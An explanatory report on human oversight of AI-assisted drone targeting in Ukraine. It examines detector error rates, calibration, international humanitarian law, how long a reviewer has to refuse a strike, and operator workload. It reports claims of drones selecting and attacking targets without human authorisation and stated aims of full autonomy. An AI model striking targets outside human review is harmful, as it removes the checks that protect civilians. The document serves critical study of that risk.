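# Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting on drones, vehicles and sensors

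## How onboard AI takes part in finding and striking a target

AI-assisted targeting uses software to find objects in sensor data, classify them as possible military targets and help a weapon reach the ones that someone has decided to attack. In Russia's war against Ukraine, more and more of this software runs on the drone, vehicle or sensor itself instead of on a distant server, which is called edge deployment. The software's most consequential output is the targeting recommendation, which marks an object as a possible target and prompts a human to approve an attack. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence maintains that a person takes the final decision. People dispute how much control this gives the person, who may have only seconds to decide, a poor picture and a radio link that fails before the weapon arrives.

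### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a Ukrainian crew is using a reconnaissance drone to watch a supply road, while a second crew waits with an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and that its pilot steers using live video from its camera. Most of what follows comes from an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point by James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine. He wrote it after more than four years of full-scale war.

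People decide where to search. Commanders set boundaries and priorities, and the crew picks its feeds and route. The software can help keep the aircraft on course, and it searches the video for shapes that resemble the vehicles, weapons and people in its training data. When it finds one, it draws a box on the crew's live display and adds a probable label, so the crew receives the detection and classification together. The box may appear before the crew has noticed anything. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, quotes one admiring description: you may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it.

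A person then looks at what is in the box. Andreasen describes this step in Avengers, a Ukrainian program that scans video from many crews at once. When Avengers flags a probable vehicle, an operator examines the picture and classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as a howitzer, or perhaps only as a car or "unknown". The operator then publishes it to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' shared digital picture of the battlefield, with the coordinates, time, image and name of whoever reported it. Avengers works across a network rather than inside one aircraft, but a crew whose box comes from an onboard chip faces the same task of checking it.

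The next step is deciding whether to attack. In Ukrainian practice, the commander responsible for the area can approve a strike with any available weapon, and has often delegated that authority in advance. Software does not take part in this decision, but it has already influenced which of the objects in view people examined.

The FPV pilot flies to the reported place, finds the vehicle again on screen and marks it. Software can then track the vehicle as it moves and steer the drone towards it. This is terminal guidance, which soldiers and makers also call target lock or last-mile targeting. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, compares it to an autopilot to which the pilot hands control for the final few hundred metres. Pilots can decline this help, and Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often do, because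 they score more kills by hand and can tell when the tracker has slipped onto the wrong feature.

The Ministry of Defence says AI also takes part in assessing what a strike hit, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони застосовують уже понад 70 систем на базі ШІ* (2026).

The person who identified the vehicle and the person who steers the weapon may be in different units, and time passes between when each of them sees it. Andreasen warns that an outdated coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place even if the drone works properly. Terminal guidance cannot correct that mistake, because the tracker follows whatever the pilot marked.

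### Why the computing moves onto the device

Jamming is the main reason for putting AI on board the drone. An FPV pilot usually needs one radio link to receive video and another to send commands, and Russia and Ukraine both jam these links along with satellite navigation. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Ukraine's interest in machine vision to drones losing the operator's signal before they reached their targets. Links can also fail without jamming, as when terrain blocks the signal while the drone descends. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that some strike drones connect to their operators through a Starlink terminal, and that a steep dive can make the antenna lose the satellite just as the attack begins (relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати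 ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, August 2026).

Distance has a similar effect. A cheap long-range drone soon flies out of radio range, and a satellite terminal often costs too much to justify fitting one, as the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* noted in 2025.

Live video from many aircraft quickly fills a network, and Kostiuk and colleagues list network saturation among the obstacles to flying drones in large groups. A drone that analyses its own images can, in principle, send a label and a location instead of video. Onboard processing also reduces delay, which matters most against fast targets. In an example reported by the Kyiv Independent, onboard software lets interceptor drones chasing Russian Shahed attack drones respond to an evasive manoeuvre without waiting for an operator to receive the video and send a command.

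Onboard AI has to run on a small computer. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian companies were training small models on small datasets so that they would run on inexpensive chips. One maker told the Kyiv Independent that its vision module cost roughly 70 dollars. Such a device is meant to work when the connection is lost, so it cannot rely on a data centre to check its results. The onboard software is therefore most useful when the operator can see the least, which creates the central difficulty for human oversight.

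The difficulty can be avoided even under jamming. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable keeps sending video and receiving commands, so a pilot can fly it all the way to the target. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both armies had run into trouble with machine vision and turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

### Navigation, detection, lock and selection

Makers and journalists use "AI drone" for aircraft that do very different things. CSIS noted in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy, and that Ukrainian sources often called any unmanned platform with some basic automatic function "autonomous". CSIS's own category "autonomous navigation" includes the last-mile approach to a target, which other analysts would call terminal guidance.

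This section distinguishes four functions. Onboard navigation works out where the drone is and how to reach the place its operator sent it, for instance by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. Detection, which here includes classification, finds and labels objects. Target lock keeps a weapon on an object that someone has already picked. Target selection is the choice of which object in view to attack.

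Target lock comes in two kinds, which a buyer could easily confuse. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic systems follow visual contrast and need no training. They track a patch of the image without identifying what it shows. More advanced systems use a trained model that recognises the type of object, which helps the drone stay on a vehicle as it drives through shadow or behind trees. Because that model is a classifier, it is technically a short step from following a chosen truck to finding one.

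Makers' success figures mostly measure how well the lock works. CSIS put the share of drones that successfully engaged their target at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the company that makes the 70-dollar module, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. That result is preliminary, and his company has a commercial interest in it. Even if both sets of figures are accurate, they measure only whether the drone reached its target, so a drone that was locked onto the wrong truck and hit it would count as a success.

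Selection is the only one of the four functions that replaces the human choice outright, but the others can have the same effect in combination. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 described a mission in which the operator guides the drone to the target area, loses contact, and leaves the drone to search for the target and identify it. If nobody checks the identification, the software determines which object the drone will strike, and the human has chosen only the area and the kind of thing to look for.

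### The loop and the law

Writers on autonomous weapons sort these arrangements by the human's place in the "loop" of decision and action. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it. A human out of the loop does neither once the system is activated.

These terms describe an attack better than they describe a machine, because the same drone can operate in more than one way. They also do not distinguish between approving an attack and being able to cancel it. A pilot who marks a vehicle and then loses the video is in the loop, having approved the attack. But if a school bus then pulls up beside the vehicle, the pilot will not see it and could not turn the drone away.

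International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, places three separate duties on attackers. The best-known wording of these duties is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions in attack* require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

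A label on a screen covers only a small part of what an attacker must judge. The label "vehicle" describes an object's shape, but whether the object is a military objective depends on its use, and an army truck and a farmer's truck may look alike from above. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software in Ukraine could tell a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian was still an unsolved problem. Proportionality depends on who else is nearby and what the strike would achieve, and the label shows neither. The duty to cancel a strike lasts as long as the attacker can still do so, which in an onboard system may mean until the link drops.

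### How much of this was in use by late 2026

In November 2024, Reuters reported in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* (The Christian Science Monitor) that Ukraine was using dozens of AI-augmented systems on a small proportion of its drone fleet. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army was using AI drones at scale, and cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw".

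Later in 2025 the Kyiv Independent nevertheless described last-mile targeting as fairly standard on FPV drones. Part of the gap is probably because some writers count simple contrast tracking as AI and others do not, and part may be real growth. By August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* listed more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems in use, over 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, and 46 AI products on the state's marketplace for military technology. These figures do not measure how many drones at the front carry the software, and the ministry's figure of 100 per cent is a goal.

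Most of the onboard AI use that analysts could confirm was for navigation and target lock. Ground vehicles lagged behind aircraft. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues found no widespread use of AI on them, partly because fighting keeps changing the terrain on which a model would have to train. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported a combat test of autonomous navigation on a ground vehicle, which its headline described as a world first. The evidence for long-range drones is more indirect. In 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров* in October 2026, the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap inferred that all of Ukraine's long-range drones must now carry AI to guide them, because Starlink does not work over Russia and a pilot could hardly be steering at the end of the flight. A year earlier, the Kyiv Independent had reported that Ukraine did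 not intend to let these drones choose targets, given how long they fly over Russian cities.

Announcements and analysis differ on target selection without a human. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, wants Ukraine to move to fully autonomous combat systems in future, OBOZ.UA's *Украина расширяет применение ИИ на фронте* reported in August 2026. One developer says his drones already searched and attacked by themselves in an earlier battlefield test, according to a New Scientist report cited by Сизов (2026) in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*. The defence ministry insists that a person makes the final choice, but it also says that the military now trusts algorithms with critical tasks up to "autonomous" strikes on targets, as quoted in Focus' *Тотальная война дронов* in September 2026.

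Several observers with different vantage points and less commercial interest disagree. Andreasen found that systems that search for, select and engage targets from end to end "remain uncommon". Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that everything then fielded had a human in the loop, though he qualified this with "to a significant degree". Kostiuk and colleagues found that operators controlled lethal decisions and that what enthusiasts called swarms were groups of three to eight drones. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk. Their agreement makes it likely that human operators still chose most targets in Ukraine in 2026. There may have been exceptions, which an army at war has reasons not to disclose.

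The evidence about Russia is older and weaker. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023 and had trouble with its target lock. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle and then swerves into a pile of debris. The makers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025, say it homes in on targets that operators have chosen. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist described Russian drones, flying in groups of two to six, that reportedly picked their own targets and needed no operator's authorisation to strike. That report still needs independent confirmation.

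Humans still choose most targets, but the care they take can vary greatly. A commander may study a vehicle from two angles and ask the crew that found it what else is on the road before approving a strike. A tired pilot may approve one by tapping a square that software has just drawn around something the pilot had not noticed, two seconds before the picture breaks up. Both count as a human in the loop. What must a person know and be able to do for such an approval to be a judgement?

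## What the onboard software recognises and how often it errs

A pilot who approves a strike on an object that software has boxed and labelled needs to know how often the software is wrong and how much a correct label helps determine whether the strike is lawful.

### From picture to labelled box

Much of the visual AI in Ukrainian drones builds on free software such as YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once"), the Kyiv Independent reported in 2025. The first YOLO, in 2016, was new because it used a single neural network to predict boxes around objects and their labels from the whole image, which made it fast enough for live video (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*).

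To train a detector, people first draw boxes on many example images and label what each box contains. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. The trained network takes in a video frame and produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score for every class it has learned. The software drops the low-scoring candidates, usually merges those that overlap, and draws the rest on the operator's screen.

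The score looks like a probability because of how the network calculates it. A common method, softmax, exponentiates the raw output for each class and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. If the raw outputs are 3 for "truck", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "background", the scores come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, the scores always add up to one, even for an object unlike anything in the training images. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees that they match how often the network is right.

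A detector is "calibrated" if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors, warns that calibration often fails when scenes differ from the training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) summarises research that found poor calibration even on familiar data. It also notes that a missed object has no score. An operator looking at an empty screen therefore cannot tell whether the software nearly flagged something.

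The alert threshold is the score below which the software shows nothing. Lowering it finds more real targets but raises more false alarms. According to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), researchers commonly fix the threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5 when they evaluate detectors, and even well-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a particular miss rate. A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector whose developers tuned its thresholds on one collection of street scenes. On a different collection, it erred mostly by missing objects.

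Even if developers solved all of these problems, and a score of 0.9 meant that the software was right nine times in ten, the score would only measure how likely the label "truck" was to be correct. The network learned from pictures labelled by object type, and none of its outputs estimates whether attacking the truck would be lawful.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Recall is the share of real targets that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. A detector can have high recall and still give alerts that are mostly wrong, especially where targets are rare.

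In an invented example, a drone passes over 1,000 objects, 20 of which are military vehicles. Its detector finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. The drone then passes over another 1,000 objects with the same software, but only 2 of these are military vehicles.

| | 20 military vehicles | 2 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts (90% of the military vehicles) | 18 | 1.8 on average |
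| Wrong alerts (2% of the rest) | about 20 | about 20 |
| Precision | about 48% | about 8% |

On the second flight the software handles about 98 per cent of all objects correctly, but eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong. If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other objects that the software wrongly flags, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For nine in ten alerts to be right on the second flight, *f* would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

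The same detector may therefore be useful over a trench line but nearly useless over a town forty kilometres behind it. Developers who test on footage full of armoured vehicles will also measure higher precision than crews will get on an ordinary road. With real detectors, *f* also varies from place to place, since a farmyard with three tractors contains more objects that could be mistaken for targets than an empty field does.

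### What the published figures leave out

The best-known Ukrainian figure comes from the Ministry of Defence, which claims in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that the Avengers program identifies 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detects a single item in 2.2 seconds. In August 2026 the ministry repeated the 70 per cent figure in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, but applied it to "all enemy targets" and listed infantry among the targets that the training data cover. Soldiers are much smaller than tanks and hide more easily, so either the system had improved or the ministry's wording is imprecise.

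The 70 per cent is a recall figure, so if it is accurate, Avengers misses three targets in ten, though that depends on how the ministry counted the ones it missed. Neither release describes the test footage, the weather or the distance, or gives a false-alarm rate. In the first invented flight above, a detector with 70 per cent recall would find 14 of the 20 military vehicles. The ministry's claim does not establish what share of the detector's alerts would be right. That share would be about 93 per cent if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other objects, but only 22 per cent if it wrongly flagged one in twenty.

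Other official statements don't give error rates either. The ministry's *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, from September 2024, gives only a count of detections, which false alarms increase just as real finds do. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says Avengers detects camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but gives no separate error rate for those conditions, where one would be most useful. An army has good reasons to keep its error rates from the enemy, but without them nobody outside can judge how much the system relies on the human check to catch mistakes. Lawyers who review a weapon before its use would also need these rates.

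The 2.2 seconds is the time the software takes to find something, excluding the time a person spends checking it. The figures also don't apply to software running on a small drone's own chip, because Avengers works across a network. However, the ministry says that models trained on the same five million labelled frames now support onboard uses. In one such use, an operator sends an unmanned system into a designated area, where it detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If nobody reviews that detection, any false alarm could lead to a strike.

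Independent tests are scarce. Liezenga and colleagues ran probably the most relevant one of 2026. They work for research institutes such as the Dutch TNO and Germany's Fraunhofer, and for arms and sensor makers including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. They tested eight families of freely available detectors, including YOLOv8, on new footage of tanks, howitzers, armoured carriers, cars and people, filmed in France and in snowy Norway. The footage had never been public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

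Liezenga and colleagues scored each detector by average precision, which summarises its precision across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counted as correct if it and the true box shared at least half of the total area they covered. The best detector scored 29.3. On footage from the air, the best score was 27.1, and the larger YOLOv8 models scored between 13 and 18. For objects under 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. The researchers had also made the task easier by merging military and civilian vehicles into one class, so a detector did not have to tell a tank from a van.

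The study shows that software which performs well on street scenes cannot simply be reused in war. Its scores do not measure how drones perform at the front. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, and some lost points because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a crew. Ukrainian developers do have battlefield images, and the study recommends training on such images.

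In the United States, Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* described a July 2026 test of interceptors that find and ram small drones by themselves. Operators and Army officials thought the software needed more work before production, even though a drone against the sky is easier to pick out than a truck in a village.

### Where the errors come from

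The software errs partly because it runs on small computers. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, bigger models generally performed better than smaller ones, but the cheap chips on strike drones can run only small models. The cameras are often poor as well. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's visual data came from cheap analogue cameras.

Recognition gets harder with distance. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of one kilometre. In an image 640 pixels across, the size Liezenga and colleagues used, a six-metre truck seen from the side would then span about four pixels, compared with about 19 at 100 metres. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War in 2025 considered FPV cameras unable to recognise targets at 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a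 current Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Both accounts can be true because following a patch of the image that a pilot has marked is easier than recognising what it shows. CSIS mentions lock-on with target recognition at up to two kilometres, which would need a much higher resolution or narrower field of view.

Detectors also fail when a scene differs from their training data. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs. Its score (average precision again, under the stricter overlap rule) fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle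 remained clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. With a drone's view from above, it would also have the problem of finding the vehicle. Using image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

The scores may not reveal such a drop. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that did well under perfect conditions but badly after a subtle change. Its real success rate was closer to 25 per cent than to the 90 per cent its confidence suggested. "It was confidently wrong," he said. The cause was a gap between training and use, which Stein and colleagues were still measuring five years later.

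More training data helps, but the number of frames is a weak guide to how much. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that the more than 800,000 frames used to train a South Korean anti-tank missile's algorithm would make less than ten hours of film, and they question whether this is enough for a weapon. The Avengers data would make about 58 hours by the same calculation. The comparison with film is a bit unfair, as Wood and colleagues partly concede, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames. Even so, a model trained on five million frames from two summers could still perform poorly in snow.

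Light and weather can spoil even a good model's input. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in Ukraine in which a strike drone searched by camera for a practice target, a car. Light rain blurred the lens and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself. Some failures would puzzle a human observer. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that looks for drones in thermal video and found that stray characters from the camera's on-screen text triggered false detections. In another sequence, the contrast of the whole picture changed suddenly, and the software lost a drone that was still clearly visible.

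Decoys cause a different kind of mistake. A detector that labels a wooden howitzer "howitzer" is doing what it was trained to do, because the decoy has the right shape. Someone has to notice that it never moves, fires or leaves tracks on the ground, which takes longer observation or a second sensor. In his Modern War Institute essay, Andreasen wants units to train against decoys and camouflage for this reason, along with conflicting classifications and out-of-date sensor tracks.

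### Type of object and legal status

Even a perfect detector would resolve little of the legal question of whether an object is a military objective. Under the First Additional Protocol, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An image comes closest to answering that question when it shows a tank, which is military by nature, but it may not show which side the tank belongs to, because both armies use Soviet designs.

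Trucks are harder to classify, because volunteers may be evacuating a village in an old army truck and soldiers often drive civilian pickups. An image can be enough if it shows ammunition crates in the back or a red cross on a military ambulance, which the law protects although it belongs to an army. Often the answer depends on information outside the image, such as where the truck came from or what a record says about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. That system was much larger than a drone's, but the failure is relevant here.

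People are even harder to classify. Soldiers are difficult to tell from civilians, and Bondar noted that the software also could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A detector may assign a score of 0.97 to "person" without assessing whether that person is a civilian, so an operator could wrongly take a high score as resolving the doubt.

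The law also forbids attacking soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A person watching clear live video can recognise raised hands and a dropped rifle, but a detector whose only relevant class is "infantry" gives a soldier the same label before and after he raises his hands. Wounds are harder to recognise, for people as well as for software. A man lying still in a thermal image may be asleep, hiding, dead or badly hurt, and watching him for several minutes may not show which.

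An image can show bystanders who are in the open and inside the frame, but not a family in the cellar of a house next to the targeted vehicle.

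## How much time and connection a human reviewer has

A crew could settle some of these doubts by watching longer. If it follows a truck for ten minutes, it may see who gets out and what they unload. But once a fast drone is flying at the truck, the reviewer has only seconds to refuse the strike.

### The time budget

The time a reviewer has can be estimated from how much closer the drone gets to the target between the alert and the last point where a refusal still works. Dividing that distance by the closing speed gives the time between those two points. The reviewer has that time minus the link delay, because the picture reaches the reviewer late and the refusal reaches the drone late.

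time to review = (alert distance − last refusal distance) / closing speed − link delay

In a hypothetical case, software draws a box around a vehicle 600 metres ahead of the drone. Jamming cuts the link when the drone is 200 metres from the vehicle, so a refusal has to arrive before then. The drone flies toward the vehicle at 25 metres per second and covers those 400 metres in 16 seconds. Delays take up 2 of those seconds, so the reviewer has 14 seconds to decide.

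These inputs are plausible for Ukraine. CSIS reported that portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and that FPV operators face signal delays of two to three seconds. It put the average range of target recognition in combat at about one kilometre, which would give the reviewer more time than in the example.

| Change to the example | Time to review |
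|---|---|
| No change | 14 seconds |
| Alert comes at 1,000 metres | 30 seconds |
| Link fails at 300 metres | 10 seconds |
| Vehicle drives towards the drone at 15 m/s | 8 seconds |
| Vehicle drives away at 15 m/s | 38 seconds |
| Drone flies at half the speed | 30 seconds |

A crew can therefore buy time by slowing down, although a slow drone is easier to shoot down.

The pilot may lose the chance to refuse a strike well before the jamming starts. CSIS reports that once a pilot has locked onto a target with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, they can make only small corrections, and only while the link holds. If the pilot in the example locked on at 400 metres and could not cancel after that, the review would last 6 seconds.

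The picture is also worst when the alert appears. With a 2-second delay, the drone sends the last image the reviewer can act on when it is about 250 metres from the vehicle. Whatever the lens, the vehicle is only 2.4 times as wide in that image as in the first one. With a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels across, a six-metre truck would grow from about 3 pixels wide to about 8.

US Patriot missile crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. This time pressure may encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong.

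### What the reviewer has to establish

Before letting the attack continue, a reviewer would ideally know the answers to these questions:

- Is the object what the label says it is, or is it a decoy, a wreck or a tractor?
- Is it the same object that the commander approved?
- Whose is it, and is it a military objective at this moment?
- Is anyone there surrendering, badly wounded or displaying a protective emblem?
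- Who else is close enough for the explosion to hurt, including people out of sight?
- What would the strike achieve, and would the expected civilian harm be excessive in relation to it?

A reviewer who recognises a combine harvester, a red cross or raised hands in a clear picture can reject the target in a second or two. A quick look is more useful for rejecting a target than for approving one, because a reviewer who notices nothing wrong in 14 seconds may have missed something.

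Assessing proportionality also requires information that the video doesn't contain, such as whether families still live on the street, what the warhead does to a nearby wall and how much the enemy depends on the vehicle. People can gather much of it before launch. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15-to-20-page document that describes the target and sets out the mission minute by minute. Analysts and intelligence officers prepare it, and he doesn't know who they are.

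The last check can be short after preparation like that. If a commander has approved a strike on a howitzer beside an empty farmhouse, the reviewer mainly has to look for signs that the farmhouse is no longer empty. When software finds a new target in mid-flight, the reviewer may have no earlier assessment to check against, and 14 seconds is too little time to start one.

### Four states of the link

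**Live video** permits the most judgement. The reviewer can keep looking, ask the pilot for another angle and call off the attack if a bus pulls up. A fibre-optic cable keeps this link working under jamming. It also lengthens the review, because the reviewer can stop the attack for as long as the drone can still turn away. If the drone could turn away until it was 50 metres from the target, and the delay were negligible, the reviewer in the example would have 22 seconds. But the drone has to carry the spool, cannot fly farther than the cable reaches and has to avoid snagging it.

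**Delayed or degraded video** may still be good enough to identify a parked howitzer, but it is much less reliable for anything that moves. If the video is 2 seconds behind, a truck travelling at 15 metres per second is already 30 metres from where the reviewer sees it, perhaps beside people at a crossroads.

Delay makes flying harder too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people operate a mobile robot remotely with delays of up to half a second. Their efficiency and accuracy fell significantly at delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds. This suggests that a pilot coping with a 2-second delay has little attention left for checking the target. It does not establish a maximum delay for reviewers, because judging a picture does not require such fast feedback. The VGI-9 display also shows the pilot when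 interference is getting worse, which is useful but gives the pilot a reason to lock on early.

**A still image or short message** lets a reviewer judge what was there when the drone recorded it. One image can show the shape of a howitzer, but not that the howitzer never moves or that a soldier has since raised his hands. If the message contains only a label and coordinates, the reviewer can check the location against a map or a list of protected sites but has to trust the identification.

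A reviewer may be able to get missing information from other people. According to Andreasen's Modern War Institute essay, a record in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' shared battlefield picture, can include earlier observations of the same object, and a strike crew can use secure chat to contact whoever reported it. The crew can ask whether a reported vehicle is still moving, if there is time to wait for an answer.

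A link can also carry commands but no video. The Lyutyi operator described targets more than 1,250 kilometres away and missions that often proceed without video, although a person largely steers the final approach. An operator without video might be able to call off a strike after a warning from someone else, but could not see the reason for it.

**With no link**, the reviewer cannot judge anything that happens after contact ends, so human review is limited to any approval given in advance. This matters most for drones that identify a target only after the operator has flown them to the area. Ukraine's defence ministry says some of the drones it sends up to 200 kilometres behind the front now work this way (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, June 2026).

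### More alerts than one person can check

A reviewer may get several alerts in quick succession. If six arrive every minute and each takes 14 seconds to check, the reviewer needs 84 seconds of checking time for every 60 available. The reviewer can give four alerts the full 14 seconds and neglect two, or give all six 10 seconds each, which leaves no time to move from one picture to the next.

Six alerts a minute is a plausible load for one operator. Andreasen describes an operator's dashboard with thirty live video feeds, chosen from a larger pool. The alerts would reach that rate if each feed raised one every five minutes. Where real targets are rare, most of the operator's attention would go to false alarms. These are reconnaissance feeds, so a backlog of alerts does less harm than it would with a strike drone already on its way.

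When several strike drones approach at once, even a modest average rate of alerts can be too much, because the time to review the second alert runs out while the reviewer is looking at the first. If alerts arrive at random, at an average of two a minute, and each takes 14 seconds to review, reviewing them takes an average of only 28 seconds a minute. But the chance that another alert arrives within 14 seconds of the last is about 37 per cent (1 − e^(−2 × 14/60)).

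Researchers use fan-out to measure how many robots one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, explains that fan-out depends on activity time, roughly how long a robot works usefully before it needs a person, and interaction time, how long the person then spends on it. In the simplest version, fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. A drone that needs 14 seconds of attention every minute would allow a fan-out of about four.

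That estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting for an operator. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used a simulation of identical, independent drones and found that including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the software acted unless the operator objected, this kind of waiting lowered the prediction by 36 per cent.

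Earlier experiments point to similar limits. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared simulator studies in which the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively ranged from 1 to 12. Where the software gave some help with navigation and the operator had to approve its proposals, the maximum was four or five. Figures of eight to twelve came from studies in which the software navigated by itself or acted unless the operator vetoed it in time. Most of these studies relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern is more informative. One person could handle more vehicles largely because they made fewer decisions about each, and in a strike, one of the decisions they no longer made might be the check on the target.

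The number of drones one person can supervise depends on what the supervision involves. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that experienced military operators could monitor up to 15 drones but manage the missions and payloads, such as cameras, of only three. The monitoring study had five participants, who checked engine readings and other technical data instead of looking for targets. When they monitored five drones, a display that showed all the data at once and marked abnormal values cut the time for checking one drone from five minutes to two.

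Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a field exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed a swarm of ground and air robots. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from body sensors, noise and a model of visual demand. It classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

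Both commanders had helped develop the system, so ordinary soldiers might have struggled more. The task also left out the hardest part of reviewing a target, which is deciding from a blurred picture whether a person is a fighter. Coded tags represented enemies and non-combatants, and the robots read the tags and looked up their meanings. The commander assigned tasks to groups of robots.

A sudden increase in workload may be harder to handle than a steady load. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. The participants were recruited through an online platform and did a simple visual task, so the study is weak evidence about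 trained crews.

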